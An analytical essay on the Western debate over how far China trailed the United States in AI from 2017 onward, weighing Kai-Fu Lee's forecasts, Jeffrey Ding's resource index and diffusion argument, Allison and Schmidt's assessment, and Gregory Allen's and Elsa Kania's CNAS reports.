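# How far behind was China in AI? The dispute among Western analysts, 2017–2024

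## What was in dispute, and Kai-Fu Lee's case for China

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to make the country the world's main centre of innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. For the next seven years people writing for Western readers disagreed about how far along China was. Some thought it was about to overtake the United States or already had. Others thought it was close behind, or that it was badly overrated.

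The plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls for China to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion renminbi. By 2025 some Chinese technologies should lead the world and the industry should pass 400 billion. By 2030 China should lead in theory, technology and applications, with an industry worth over a trillion. The State Council also acknowledged that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed.

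The plan alarmed Washington, and investment in Chinese AI made the plan look credible. In 2017 Chinese start-ups received nearly half of the world's AI funding, passing American start-ups for the first time, according to CB Insights figures that the business magazine The Wire China cited in an early 2025 profile of the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The Trump and Biden administrations then placed restrictions on Chinese AI companies and imposed export controls, which limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

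Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who once ran Google's China business, published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018. That year Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, scored national AI resources with an index. He later argued that what counts is how widely a technology spreads. Gregory Allen's 2019 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew on conversations in China and cited Lee. In 2023 Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs*, with Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner and investor Jenny Xiao, that China's language models were well short of America's.

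Unlike the others discussed here, Lee is hardly a Western analyst. He comes from Taiwan, went to school in Tennessee, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, gave up his US citizenship in 2011 and invests from Beijing. But Western analysts largely debated the question as he had framed it. He wrote the book in English, US senators read advance copies, and it reached number six on the *New York Times* bestseller list.

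### Ahead in what?

"Who is ahead?" combines several questions. The most obvious is who leads at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date. The capability gap is the difference between what the best Chinese and the best American systems can do at that date. A second question is who has more of the resources that go into AI (researchers, data, chips, money), which may or may not produce good systems. A third is who gets more out of AI. A country can trail at the frontier and still benefit more because its firms and public services adopt AI faster; economists call this spread diffusion. A fourth is whether the country that is behind is catching up.

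The State Council's own assessment varied by measure. It claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition and second place in scientific papers and patents, but conceded in the same few paragraphs that China was weak in chips.

Analysts often express the capability gap as a lag in months, meaning the time since American systems first did what the best Chinese systems do now. This is easy to misread as a forecast of how long China will take to catch up. If a Chinese model in January 2024 matches what an American model first did in January 2023, the lag is twelve months. It will still be twelve months in 2030 if both countries improve at the same pace, but the Chinese developers will draw level in January 2025 if they make two years' worth of American progress every year.

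Lee gave an extreme example from 01.AI, the company he founded in 2023. Hetzner (2024), in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*, reported his belief that it had gone from eight years behind firms like OpenAI to less than one year behind in a single year. If he was right, a 2023 prediction that the company would take until 2031 to catch up would have been badly wrong. On Lee's figures, it covered more than eight years of American progress in one, which is conceivable only because a follower can start from methods others have already worked out.

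### From discovery to implementation

*AI Superpowers* starts from Lee's view that deep learning, a method in which a program picks out patterns from very large sets of examples, was the only true breakthrough in AI research in about sixty years. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, wrote that deep learning had moved AI "from the era of discovery to the era of implementation". The book usually calls the second period the age of implementation, a time when applying known AI methods matters more than discovering new ones. Lee compares it to the period after Edison, when thousands of engineers found uses for electricity without needing to be Edisons themselves.

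The rest of Lee's argument depends on this premise, and he knew it. At a New York event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018), he said he was assuming that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, and added that this "may very well be wrong". If another breakthrough did come, he expected the US to lead it.

Lee names four building blocks for success at implementation, in a passage of the book quoted by SuperSummary's *AI Superpowers*: plenty of data, persistent entrepreneurs, a good supply of trained AI scientists, and a supportive government.

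Lee's case rests mainly on data. According to Yin (2020), in *Book review*, Lee argues that an algorithm built by a handful of middling engineers usually beats one built by a world-class expert if the engineers have much more data. At the New York event Lee guessed, in round numbers, that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American equivalent, and that each user generated three to four times as much data because people in China pay, order food, shop and rent bicycles by phone. Together, these estimates give the Chinese company roughly ten times the data. Ding would soon test whether the advantage was real.

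Lee argues that copying made Chinese firms tougher. More than 5,000 companies, including Groupon, tried to run group-buying sites in China, and Meituan won by repeatedly reworking its business. Yin noted that by July 2020 the market valued Meituan at $130 billion and Groupon at just over $500 million. This is good evidence against the charge that Chinese companies only copy, but weaker evidence about AI, because Meituan was competing on delivery and discounts.

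Lee's claim about scientists was about their numbers. He granted that the US had ten times as many "super experts" as China, out of perhaps a thousand worldwide. But he thought China already had more of the top hundred thousand scientists, and a lot more of the top million. His venture fund, Sinovation Ventures, also found that authors with Chinese names wrote 23% of the papers in the hundred leading AI journals and conferences in 2006, and 43% in 2015. This is weak evidence for China's strength, because an author with a Chinese name may work in California rather than Beijing.

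Lee cited the 2017 plan and high-speed rail as evidence of government support. He compared the plan to President Kennedy's moon speech because of the effort it set off. China had no high-speed rail lines in 2007, but by 2017 it had more than the rest of the world combined. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's funding for AI research.

Lee claimed less for China than his book's reputation suggests. He told the New York audience that China was arguably "out-monetizing and out-implementing the U.S." but remained "substantially behind" in the technology itself. In the terms above, he put China ahead in use and in most resources, and behind but gaining in the best systems.

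### Four waves and several deadlines

Lee divided applications of AI into four waves, all under way at once. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases, and chooses which advertisement or video to show next. Business AI uses records that organisations already hold to help a bank spot fraud, for example, or a hospital find patterns in its patients' results. Perception AI adds cameras and microphones, which allow face recognition, voice assistants and shops without cashiers. Autonomous AI adds movement, as in driverless cars, warehouse robots and a $300,000 robot dishwasher from one of Lee's own companies.

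Lee didn't think China led in every area of AI. In an interview with McKinsey, he said the US led in internet AI, though Chinese companies were catching up thanks to their data. He thought the US had a substantial lead in business AI that would probably last "for five years or longer", because most Chinese firms had not yet organized their records into a usable form. He considered China strongest in perception, and told the New York audience that the world's most valuable companies in speech recognition, computer vision and face recognition were all Chinese. A company's valuation, however, reflects what investors expect of it and is only a loose measure of how good its systems are.

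Accounts of Lee's overall forecast give different dates. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summarised the book as predicting that China would overtake the US within a decade. Xing (2018), in *A tale of two tech giants*, reported a forecast of a slight Chinese lead in five years. A notice of one of Lee's talks, NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, said China might pass the US in business AI in as little as two years. That is hard to reconcile with what he told McKinsey, unless "business AI" in the notice means something looser than the second wave. Xing also quoted Lee as saying that the US led fundamental research "by at least 10 years". Lee saw no contradiction with his forecast, because academic research is open and anyone can build on it.

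### How the forecasts did

Lee's five-year forecast was that China would edge ahead in AI by 2023. In March of that year he founded 01.AI to build large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. He later said he did so because otherwise "Chinese businesses and people would fall way behind". The Wire China's profile, two years later, put the size of China's AI sector at a quarter of America's, about level with Britain's.

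After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the dispute was about general-purpose language models, which are not among Lee's four waves. Lee had written in 2018 that AI worked only in "clearly defined single domains", that general AI needed dozens of big breakthroughs, and that there was no engineering path to it. Four years later, a single system could draft a contract, translate it and write computer code.

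Lee could reply that LLMs are still implementation, because they are deep learning with much more data and engineering. I think this is partly right, but the inputs that mattered weren't the ones he had counted.

Developers trained the early models mostly on public text, much of it in English, so years of Chinese data on takeaway orders and bicycle rides helped little. Computing power mattered a great deal. Yin lists it among the three pillars of a successful algorithm in Lee's account, but it is not one of the four national building blocks. The State Council had named high-end chips as a Chinese weakness a year before the book came out, and export controls later targeted those chips.

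The most accurate part of Lee's case was his caveat that the US would probably lead if a disruptive new technology arrived. One did arrive, and the US led it.

Lee's account of the individual waves has held up better than his headline claim, at least by his own assessment. In October 2025, VentureBeat reported, he put China ahead in consumer AI and robotics, and the US ahead in AI for companies and in frontier research. That roughly matches his 2018 account, except for robotics, where he had not put China ahead.

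### The reviewers, and Lee's own money

The most useful criticism came from Preston McAfee, an economist who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft. *Review of AI Superpowers* warmly recommends Lee's book but complains that, for all his emphasis on data, he "makes a series of forecasts with no data whatsoever behind them". McAfee particularly disputed China's data advantage. Lee argues that the Chinese market is so peculiar that only local companies can succeed in it. If so, McAfee answered, data from that market will be close to useless anywhere else. This objection is hard to answer because Lee uses the market's peculiarity to explain why Silicon Valley failed in China, but also expects data from that market to make Chinese firms world leaders.

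McAfee also pointed out that data loses value at very different speeds. A labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as useful after fifty years, while data about news loses half its value in less than a day. A bigger flow of data is therefore decisive in web search but matters much less in classifying photographs. Visa handles mobile payments' closest equivalent, card transactions, on a scale similar to WeChat Pay's, and two companies hold most of the Chinese mobile payment records. McAfee was scathing about the fraud and dirty tricks that Lee describes with some admiration. He thought that kind of competition produces companies like Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

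Some of McAfee's arguments look weaker now. He thought driverless cars were becoming a more distant prospect, but driverless taxis have since gone into service in both countries. He also cited the poor record of Chinese internet companies abroad as evidence against Lee, who by January 2025 could point to TikTok, Temu and Shein.

In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*, McGregor calls Lee a friend and complains only that the book's title undersells its contents. He does not object to Lee's thesis about China, and he adds looser privacy rules to the list of Chinese advantages.

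Neither reviewer dwells on Lee's financial interest in Chinese AI. Lee told his New York audience that Sinovation invested "basically" only in China and that AI was its biggest area. By early 2025, according to The Wire China, the fund managed $3 billion and had backed over 400 companies, including the face-recognition firm Megvii. Its investors included Chinese government bodies, among them the Xiamen Municipal Finance Bureau, with roughly $68 million. A widespread belief that China was about to win in AI would have helped the value of the fund's investments. But his work as an investor also gave Lee a close view of Chinese start-ups that few American authors could match, so his descriptions of companies deserve more trust than his forecasts for the country.

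### What Lee said after 2023

From 2023 Lee was also selling models, so his statements about the lag should be read with that in mind. When he unveiled 01.AI in July 2023, he called LLMs a "historical opportunity" that China could not miss, as TechNode (2023) reported. In March 2024 he claimed to have closed an eight-year gap to under twelve months. Two months later he was gloomier. Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*, quoted him as saying that no Chinese chatbot had yet been "good enough", and that when OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived "we will be steps behind".

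Lee's estimates of the lag then began to fall. In September 2024 he put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind and weaker ones about fifteen, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*, and predicted that AI apps would spread faster in China. In October he put the gap at five months, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). His company, 01.AI, was launching Yi-Lightning, a model that had just passed the 13 May version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public blind test. The five months run from the date of that version to the launch of Yi-Lightning, so this is a lag in the strict sense, though measured on one test with his own product. By March 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable reasoning model, Lee told Reuters in an interview carried by The News International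 that China was "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in some specific areas.

The latest figure is larger. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Lee put China's open-weight models six to twelve months behind the biggest American developers. Open-weight models are those whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. The estimates cover different things: Lee's company, selected technologies and, most recently, open-weight models only. Still, "under twelve months" in March 2024 and "six to twelve" in November 2026 are similar. If both are about right, Chinese developers improved at close to the American pace for more than two and a half years without catching up. In the same interview, Lee said the US was still "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

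## Measuring national resources: Jeffrey Ding's index and his argument about adoption

Lee argued mainly from what he had seen as an investor. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, used national statistics. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) came out in March, six months before *AI Superpowers*. It set out to correct four common beliefs about Chinese AI policy, including the belief that China was winning, and concluded that China's AI capabilities were about half of America's.

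The "half" comes from his AI Potential Index (AIPI), which estimates a country's share of world AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 100 would mean complete control of AI technology.

### How the index works

Ding treated hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector as the four drivers of AI development. He could not measure any of them directly, so he used proxy statistics, each expressed as a share of the world total.

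| Driver | Proxy measure | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Funding for makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
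| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

US: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

Weighting the index's inputs equally was a convenience, but no better set of weights was available. Ding noted that AI experts surveyed on how much each input mattered to progress gave widely varying answers.

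Every proxy in the table measures resources or business activity, not what Chinese or American AI systems could do. Ding's phrase "AI capabilities" could easily mislead readers on this point. A country with half its rival's resources might build systems that are just as good, or much worse, so the scores of 17 and 33 don't measure a capability gap and can't be converted into a lag in months.

Ding was otherwise careful about the index, calling it a first-cut estimate and telling readers to trust the relative sizes more than the numbers. He said that some things, such as data quality or the presence of a few geniuses, could not be quantified. He also warned that his conference figures stopped in 2015, a long time ago in this field.

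China's share of AI funding varied greatly with the years chosen. It had 6.6% of investment in AI companies over 2012–2016 but 48% of start-up funding in 2017, up from 11.3% the year before. Another source that Ding cites put China's share of AI funding at 33%, five times the 6.6% in his table. Ding left supercomputers out of the index, although China had 159 of the world's top 500 in June 2017, compared with 168 for the US.

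The recalculations below are not Ding's. They apply his method to his own figures, changing one choice at a time.

| Version of the index | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 | 33 |
| Without 2017 start-up funding | 14 | 33 |
| Without 2012–2016 investment | 20 | 32 |
| With supercomputers added to hardware | 19 | 31 |
| Without the data driver | 16 | 42 |

China's score ranges from about 40% to about 60% of America's, so "about half" is a fair reading of these statistics. No single choice of years or proxies would have put China ahead.

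### Could data outweigh everything else?

Data was the only driver on which China led. Lee thought this lead could be decisive, and so did Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, who called data the "primary means of production". Ding took the claim from Lu and used the index to ask how important data would have to be for Lu to be right.

His method was to multiply the data score by a number x, divide each of the other scores by x, and find the x at which the two countries tie:

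20x + (5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9)/x = 5.5x + (46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1)/x

14.5x = 76.1/x

x² ≈ 5.2, so x ≈ 2.29

Ding wrote that data would need to matter "over four times" as much as each other driver, apparently because he multiplied data's weight by a factor of more than two and divided the other weights by the same factor. The exact ratio is the square of that factor, or about 5.2, which would make data nearly two-thirds of the index.

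If the weights stay equal, China's share of the world's data would have to exceed America's by 76 percentage points for the scores to tie, for example 80% against 4%. No one in this dispute had documented a lead nearly that large.

All this assumes that the proxies are accurate, and the one for data is the weakest in the table. Ding had found forecasts of China's share of world data (20% by 2020, 30% by 2030) but none for the US, so he used mobile users instead. His US figure of 416.7 million is well above the country's population, so it must count subscriptions rather than people. The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. China's 20% share for 1.4 billion users implies a world total of 7 billion, while the American figures imply about 7.6 billion. Using the larger total for both would cut China's share to about 18.5% and leave its index score at 17.

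A bigger problem is that the number of phone subscriptions doesn't measure how much data their owners produce or who gets to use it. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Ding cited a 2017 report, co-written by Lee, which claimed that Chinese consumers made fifty times as many mobile payments as Americans. If payments are the better measure, counting phones understates China's lead. But American companies collect data from users worldwide, and a count of phones in the US misses the users abroad.

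Ding had other doubts about the data advantage. China's closed internet gives its companies a large market to themselves but also cuts them off from data pooled across borders. A new data protection law might end the lax privacy rules that many observers thought would help Chinese companies. And future algorithms might need less ready-made data because developers can, for example, train robots in simulation. Ding credited this last point to Helen Toner, later his co-author.

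### Allison and Schmidt read the indicators the other way

In August 2020 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used the same kind of evidence to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their Belfer Center essay, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, calls China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications of AI. They expected the US to keep a narrow lead for five years before China caught up and quickly passed it.

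They grouped their indicators under six headings: consumer markets, financial markets, publications and patents, international competitions, talent, and the national environment. WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the US. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest. China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the US that year, had 219 of the 500 fastest supercomputers to America's 116, and produced three times as many computer science graduates. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle projected that China would lead in the most-cited 10% of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

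Similar statistics can put China at half the American level or at parity, partly because analysts select different ones. Allison and Schmidt reported that Chinese start-ups took half of the world's venture capital for AI in 2018, and American firms 40%. The article they cite dates from before the end of 2018, and the numbers match, after rounding, the 48% and 38% in Ding's table, so these are probably the 2017 figures with the wrong year. Ding's index gives that statistic one-twelfth of the total weight and also includes an investment figure that strongly favours the United States, but Allison and Schmidt left the second figure out. They also relied on raw counts of patents and graduates, which favour a country of 1.4 billion people, though they warned that patents vary in quality.

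Their essay is not independent support for Lee either, because Allison and Schmidt cite his book for their account of China's AI push and for the role of data, and Lee showed Allison around Beijing's technology district. They call China the Saudi Arabia of data. In a later interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding discussed why data may not be like oil at all.

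They made the same reservation as Lee, that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were an era of implementation, but the US would if the big advances came from breakthroughs. They expected America to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for a decade, but underestimated how much this mattered because they believed that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power", a view that language models soon undermined. Their five years ended in August 2025, and more than a year later even Lee still put China's open-weight models behind the leading American developers.

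### Adoption instead of invention

By 2023 Ding thought that he and other analysts had been measuring the wrong things. Papers, patents and start-up funding indicate a country's capacity to invent, but he argued that economic growth depends more on how well a country spreads inventions through its economy, wherever they came from.

This applies especially to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which keep improving, find uses in almost every industry and need further inventions in those industries to produce their benefits. Ding told Kuo (2025), in the interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on the channels between it and places like Iowa City, where he grew up. His main historical example is the US between 1870 and 1914. Germany made the celebrated breakthroughs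 in chemicals, but American firms adopted machine tools in almost every branch of industry, and the American economy grew faster.

Ding (2023) applied the idea to China in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. He took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators, and sorted the indicators into innovation and diffusion. For example, he put the quality of a country's top three universities under innovation and the strength of links between universities and businesses under diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings in each group, so a lower number is better. The table gives the results along with his other main comparisons.

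| Indicator | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology (2017) | 83 | 16 |
| Share of firms using cloud computing (2018) | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference (2020–2021) | 29 | 159 |

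China almost matches the US on innovation but ranks about twenty places below it on diffusion. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and says the Soviet Union had one too, which is why Western observers overrated Soviet technology.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding added evidence about why adoption is slow. By 2020, fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had started using data-based predictions. Cloud services are the obvious way to deliver AI to such companies, but internet censorship and rules on storing data inside China make foreign services hard to reach. Large state-owned firms are also wary of handing over their data. Censorship also conflicts with chatbots that will write about any subject. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true, though the government later relaxed some provisions.

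I find the direction of this evidence convincing, but not its precision. Ding himself decided which indicators belonged in which group. When he presented the evidence to the Senate, the technology ranking was six years old and the cloud figures were five. Some of the gap also exists because China is poorer. Villages without broadband lower the national ranking, but they are weak evidence of whether factories in Shenzhen use AI. The university comparison counts institutions rather than students, so it shows how widely AI expertise is spread, not how many engineers China trains.

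Ding is also wrong to describe his opponents Allison and Schmidt as preoccupied with innovation. They warned specifically that China might overtake the US in *applying* AI, and their first piece of evidence was consumer adoption. Lee's "age of implementation" also rests on the idea that using AI can matter more than inventing it. All four writers accept this, but they disagree about whether China is good at using AI.

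Reviewers of Ding's 2024 book on the subject raised broader doubts in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner objected that the theory is of little use for looking ahead, because it is hard to know in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. David Kang thought Ding had underrated population, since China, with four times as many people, can match the American economy at a quarter of American output per person. Ding replied that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65% of America's, is still short of the 71% that Japan reached in the 1990s. Ding's argument fits Japan better than China, because Japan's output per person was already about 85% of the American level when its economy reached 71%, which left it far less room to grow.

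### Mobile payments and AI Plus

Mobile payments are the obvious counterexample to a diffusion deficit. China changed how a billion people pay for things within a few years, which doesn't look like slow adoption. By Allison and Schmidt's figures, Chinese consumers made $19 trillion of mobile payments in 2018, when Americans had yet to reach $1 trillion.

Ding accepts the example but treats it, along with high-speed rail, as an exception. He thinks China deploys technology well at large scale in a few areas, mostly consumer-facing ones, while its businesses have been slow to adopt industrial software, robots and smart sensors. The distinction has some basis, since a shopkeeper can take mobile payments with a printed code, but a manufacturer that wants AI to predict breakdowns needs sensors, usable records and staff who understand both. Lee had made the same point about Chinese companies' records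 in 2018.

In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) also distinguishes AI from mobile payments. When China rolled out mobile payments, the core technology already worked and companies only needed capital to reach more users. He doubts that AI is at that stage and points out that investors have become much more reluctant to fund Chinese technology companies.

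According to PYMNTS's *How China's Super-App Ecosystem Is Accelerating AI Adoption*, Alibaba put its Qwen assistant inside its shopping and payment apps, where it reached 300 million monthly users by early 2026. If the apps that spread mobile payments can now spread AI, payments may be a more important exception than Ding allowed.

The Chinese government has adopted priorities close to Ding's. In August 2025 it announced a policy called AI Plus. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* explains that the plan calls for deep integration of AI in six fields by 2027, with over 70% use of AI agents and new smart devices, rising to over 90% by 2030. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor who spoke about the plan at Davos in January 2026, noted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the document never mentions artificial general intelligence or chips, because the government's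 emphasis is on adoption. These targets show what officials want, but not whether companies are meeting them. In the October 2025 roundtable, Ding still considered the US "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI.

### How fast is China adopting AI?

Estimates of consumer use in China differ widely. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025, according to The Wire China. China Innovation Watch reported 602 million users that December, or 42.8% of the population, up from about 249 million a year earlier. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as use. Many people run adapted versions of open-weight models that are hard to track, while others come across AI in an app without seeking it out.

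China Innovation Watch concluded that China was still behind, because a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI. That comparison is unfair to China because the Chinese percentage includes children and the elderly. A figure for working-age people alone would be higher and might well close the gap. By August 2026, S&P Global (2026) found that 89% of online adults in China used generative AI, more than in India or South Korea. This leaves out everyone who is offline, but it makes a large deficit among consumers unlikely.

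However, using a chatbot occasionally is very different from reorganising a business around one. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) says chatbot adoption in China is "broad but remains shallow". Ding had made a similar point about the rest of the world, citing a 2024 survey in which only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT daily.

The evidence is thinner for businesses, which matter most to Ding's argument. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, judged in July 2025 that local adoption of language models was high but that hardware problems were holding back wider deployment. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, found manufacturers starting to use AI in core production, though still at an early stage and short of good data and engineers. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* points to a shift towards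 company use and puts China ahead in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But token counts don't distinguish trivial uses from those that change how a company works. None of these sources compares the share of Chinese and American firms that use AI in their main work, which would best test Ding's claim.

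## Interviews in China: Gregory Allen's report and other work at CNAS

Gregory Allen went to China to find out how its leaders saw their own position in AI, which neither Lee's investments nor Ding's statistics could show. He made four trips in the second half of 2018, two to Beijing for a diplomatic forum and a military forum, one to Hong Kong for an investors' conference, and one to Shenzhen for a fact-finding tour. He met dozens of people, including foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research bodies, think-tank scholars and company executives. He also read Chinese plans and white papers, partly in translations by Ding and others.

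Allen published the results in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the judgements about the gap are Allen's own. They aren't fully independent of the other cases, because Allen cited Lee and thanked Graham Allison and Helen Toner for their comments.

### What the conversations could show

This kind of evidence is good for learning what people believe and intend, especially when they admit weaknesses to their own side. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior Chinese legislators that American companies held the upper hand in AI chips, operating systems and open-source algorithms. He said China must not repeat the disaster of the recent US ban on sales to ZTE, which had nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. However, a scientist who wants more money for Chinese chips has his own reasons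 to stress the problem.

What Chinese officials tell foreigners has to be interpreted more carefully. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told the diplomatic forum that countries should cooperate to head off the threat of AI, and Chinese diplomats said much the same to Allen in private. Allen compared these statements with China's conduct. A Chinese manufacturer had sold the United Arab Emirates a drone that it advertised as carrying out precision strikes autonomously. At the United Nations, China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. Allen didn't conclude that the officials were lying, since states have often deplored arms races while taking part in them.

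In a 2018 white paper on AI security, a Chinese government think tank urged Beijing to avoid an arms race, which Allen took as a sign of Chinese concern. But the same white paper summarises an earlier report that Allen had co-written, so some of the concern he found in China may have come from American work.

The conversations were much weaker evidence of who was ahead, because officials who believe that China has caught up may be wrong. For rankings, Allen relied on a July 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its researchers ranked China first in AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital, and second in the number of AI companies and the size of its talent pool. More than half of the Chinese papers were international collaborations. Ding, Allison and Schmidt used similar counts.

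Allen's examples of Chinese strength are mixed. DJI had 74% of the world market for consumer drones, but it developed all its flight software in California, and American parts made up 35% of the cost of materials. The face-recognition company SenseTime claimed more than 160 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), supposedly more than the world's top-ranked supercomputer. It reported having 15,000 chips, which works out to about 11 trillion calculations a second for each chip. No chip of that kind was so fast at the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, so SenseTime was almost certainly counting lower-precision calculations.

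Allen's conversations did help him judge Parrots, the framework SenseTime had built for developing AI software. The company had announced it more than two years earlier, but none of the Chinese computer scientists he met outside SenseTime had heard of it.

### In the first rank, with four weaknesses

By mid-2018, Chinese leaders believed their country was already among the leading countries in AI, a goal the State Council had set for 2020. Allen thought they were right about both research and products. But the people he met repeatedly mentioned China's weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software frameworks and semiconductors.

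The Tsinghua researchers counted 18,232 AI specialists in China and 28,536 in the United States. The gap was proportionally much wider among top specialists, with 977 in China and 5,518 in the United States, and China ranked eighth in the world. Lee thought this mattered little in an age of implementation, and some researchers at leading Western institutions agreed, because other laboratories quickly reproduce any breakthrough. Many of the people Allen spoke to disagreed and expected the shortage to hold China back.

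Standards and frameworks matter because other developers build on them. A company whose patents are essential to a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it, as the American chip designer Qualcomm did with an early mobile phone standard. Huawei and ZTE had since won hundreds of such patents in 5G, and Chinese officials hoped to repeat this in AI. China was much weaker in frameworks. The most popular ones, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, all came from elsewhere.

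In semiconductors, China was good at design and poor at manufacturing. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means denser circuits. Huawei had designed one of the world's first two 7 nm smartphone processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made it. The best Chinese factories were only just introducing 14 nm technology in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung.

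Allen still did not expect China to stagnate as the Soviet Union had. Soviet planners gave smuggled chipmaking equipment mainly to the military, so their industry never became large enough to compete. China used foreign technology, legally acquired or not, to build companies that could sell abroad. Ding later drew the opposite lesson from the Soviet case, that impressive inventions can hide slow adoption. Both could be right, since a country can have excellent exporters and thousands of small firms that barely use computers.

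### Kania and Scharre on military AI

In *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report published fifteen months before Allen's, Elsa Kania (2017) studied Chinese military AI through written sources instead of interviews. Kania, who is fluent in Mandarin, reviewed official plans, academic articles, technical publications and press reports. She found that China still trailed in cutting-edge research and was short of skilled people, but might equal or surpass the US, helped by state funding, large amounts of data and close ties between private companies and the armed forces. The title refers to a point some Chinese military thinkers expected, at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

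Kania and Allen both described a Chinese hope of "leapfrogging" the US military. In this theory, American strength in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft could become a handicap, because the interests behind those weapons would keep them funded while China bought cheap autonomous ones. These accounts are good evidence of what Chinese strategists wanted, but it is much harder to learn from published sources whether their weapons worked. According to a later essay from the Hoover Institution, a Chinese state company flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones, but observers could not tell how autonomous they were.

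Kania's evidence on talent also shows how much such figures depend on the method of counting. She cited LinkedIn data showing 850,000 filled AI positions in the US and 50,000 in China, a ratio of 17 to 1. The Tsinghua count of specialists from the same year gives a ratio of less than 2 to 1. LinkedIn counts jobs listed on an American website that relatively few Chinese workers use, while the Tsinghua researchers counted a much smaller group of people. Neither figure by itself is strong evidence of which country builds better systems.

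Paul Scharre, who directed Kania's programme at CNAS, wrote in his preface to her report only that China was "poised to be a major player". His 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* names data, computing power, talent and institutions as the areas of competition. Allen listed both talent and computing power among China's weaknesses.

### Why Allen expected competition to turn on chips

Allen accepted that data had been a major source of advantage, but gave two reasons why China's lead in data might count for less than Lee thought. First, most training data is useful only for a particular application, so health records don't help train a driverless car. Second, developers can sometimes replace real data with synthetic data, made by simulation, as Ding had also noted, or by having a program play against itself.

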